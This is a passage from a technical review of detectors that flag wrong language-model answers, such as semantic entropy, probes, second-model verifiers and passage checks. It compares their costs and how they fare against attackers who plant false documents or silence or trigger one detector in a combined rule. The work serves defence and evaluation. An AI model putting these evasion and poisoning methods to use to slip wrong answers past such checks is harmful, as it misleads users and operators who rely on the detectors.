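| Second model | Reasoned: resists if it never receives them | Reasoned: fails if it receives them | Reasoned: unaffected | Reasoned: unaffected | Measured: depends on the attacker's access |
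| Ensembles | Unknown | Reasoned: fails if all members receive them | Reasoned: partly resists | Reasoned: partly resists | Unknown |
| Passage checks | Reasoned: no help | Measured: blocks most | Reasoned: no help | Unknown | Measured: up to 35% get through |

The measured results in the first column come from Bakman and colleagues, who tested families of estimators. They computed semantic entropy with the 2023 formula and ran the probe only on Llama-3-8B. In the last column, the results for token evidence, probes and the second model come from models that answer questions about images. Passage checks were evaluated by whether the attacker succeeded in changing the answer, not by an uncertainty score.

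Against false documents, only the passage check has been shown to work in tests, and an attacker who plants several pages can break the assumptions it relies on. The graded-similarity entry for split clusters refers to Kernel Language Entropy.

### What the extra evidence costs

Plain semantic entropy needs eleven generated answers per question, ten for the score and one for the user. TopK uses the same ten and adds no model calls. A probe needs no samples because it uses the model's internal state, which exists before the answer does. Phillips and colleagues combined their probe with the average token probability of a single answer and got an average AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy from ten samples. The gap was wider on biomedical questions, at 0.73 and 0.76.

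The classifier by Bera and colleagues used 31 signals, which took up to 30 calls to compute. A version with four signals and five calls scored 0.780, against 0.789 for the full set in the same comparison, so most of the calls added very little. As its algorithm is written, the passage filter generates three answers, one to measure attention, one after reordering the passages and a final one from the passages that remain.

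The cost of a second model depends on when the system consults it. For systems that pass some questions on to a larger model, Pishehvar and colleagues derive the minimum price gap from the cost per question:

k + r·γ

Here k is the number of samples, r is the share of questions passed to the large model, and γ is the price of a large-model answer relative to a small-model one. Using the large model for every question costs γ per question, so sampling saves money only if γ is greater than k/(1 − r). With ten samples, this minimum is 11.1 if 10 percent of questions are passed on and 14.3 if 30 percent are. With five samples and 30 percent passed on, it is 7.1.

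Such systems send high-entropy questions to a second model, but that model is most useful on the unanimous answers, where the samples give no warning. If 60 percent of the answers are unanimous and the system sends all of those to the large model, γ must exceed 25. A verifier that only processes a finished answer takes less compute than one that writes its own, so the design by Tan and colleagues needs less compute than this figure suggests. An operator who cannot check every unanimous answer could check a random share of them. This would miss most individual errors but could reveal that a planted document is causing many of them.

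### Whether each added signal is a new target

One objection to these designs is that every added signal gives an attacker another thing to manipulate. Whether this weakens the system depends on how it combines the signals. Suppose two independent detectors each accept 30 percent of wrong answers and flag 10 percent of right ones, and an attacker gains full control of the second. If the system accepts an answer only when both detectors accept it, the attacker can raise the share of wrong answers accepted from 9 percent to 30 percent, which is the rate for the first detector alone. If one acceptance is enough, the attacker can get every wrong answer accepted. The stricter rule flags 19 percent of right answers even without an attack, and the attacker can use it to get every right answer flagged.

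| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, no attack | Wrong answers accepted, second detector silenced | Right answers flagged, no attack | Right answers flagged, second detector triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag if either detector does | 9% | 30% | 19% | 100% |
| Flag only if both do | 51% | 100% | 1% | 10% |

With the "either" rule, an attacker who silences the second detector leaves the system no worse than it was without that detector. However, triggering one detector is enough to get every right answer flagged. With the "both" rule, silencing one detector is enough to keep wrong answers from being flagged.

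In practice the "either" rule is less safe than it appears in the table. Few operators would accept a rise in false alarms from 10 to 19 percent, so they would make both detectors less sensitive until the combined rate was 10 percent again. Each detector would then flag only about 5 percent of right answers and would also catch fewer wrong ones. If an attacker evades the second detector, the first catches fewer wrong answers than it would have if used alone at a 10 percent false alarm rate.

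An average of scores falls between the two rules, and its safety depends on how far a single score can move. Pawar and colleagues found that the variance term in TopK occasionally takes extreme values, so one odd sample could push a correct answer over the threshold even if every other signal is low. Bera and colleagues limit each signal to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles, which caps its influence on the average. The cap also limits genuine warnings, so it may be better to give a strong signal from an independent second model its own rule instead of including it in the average.
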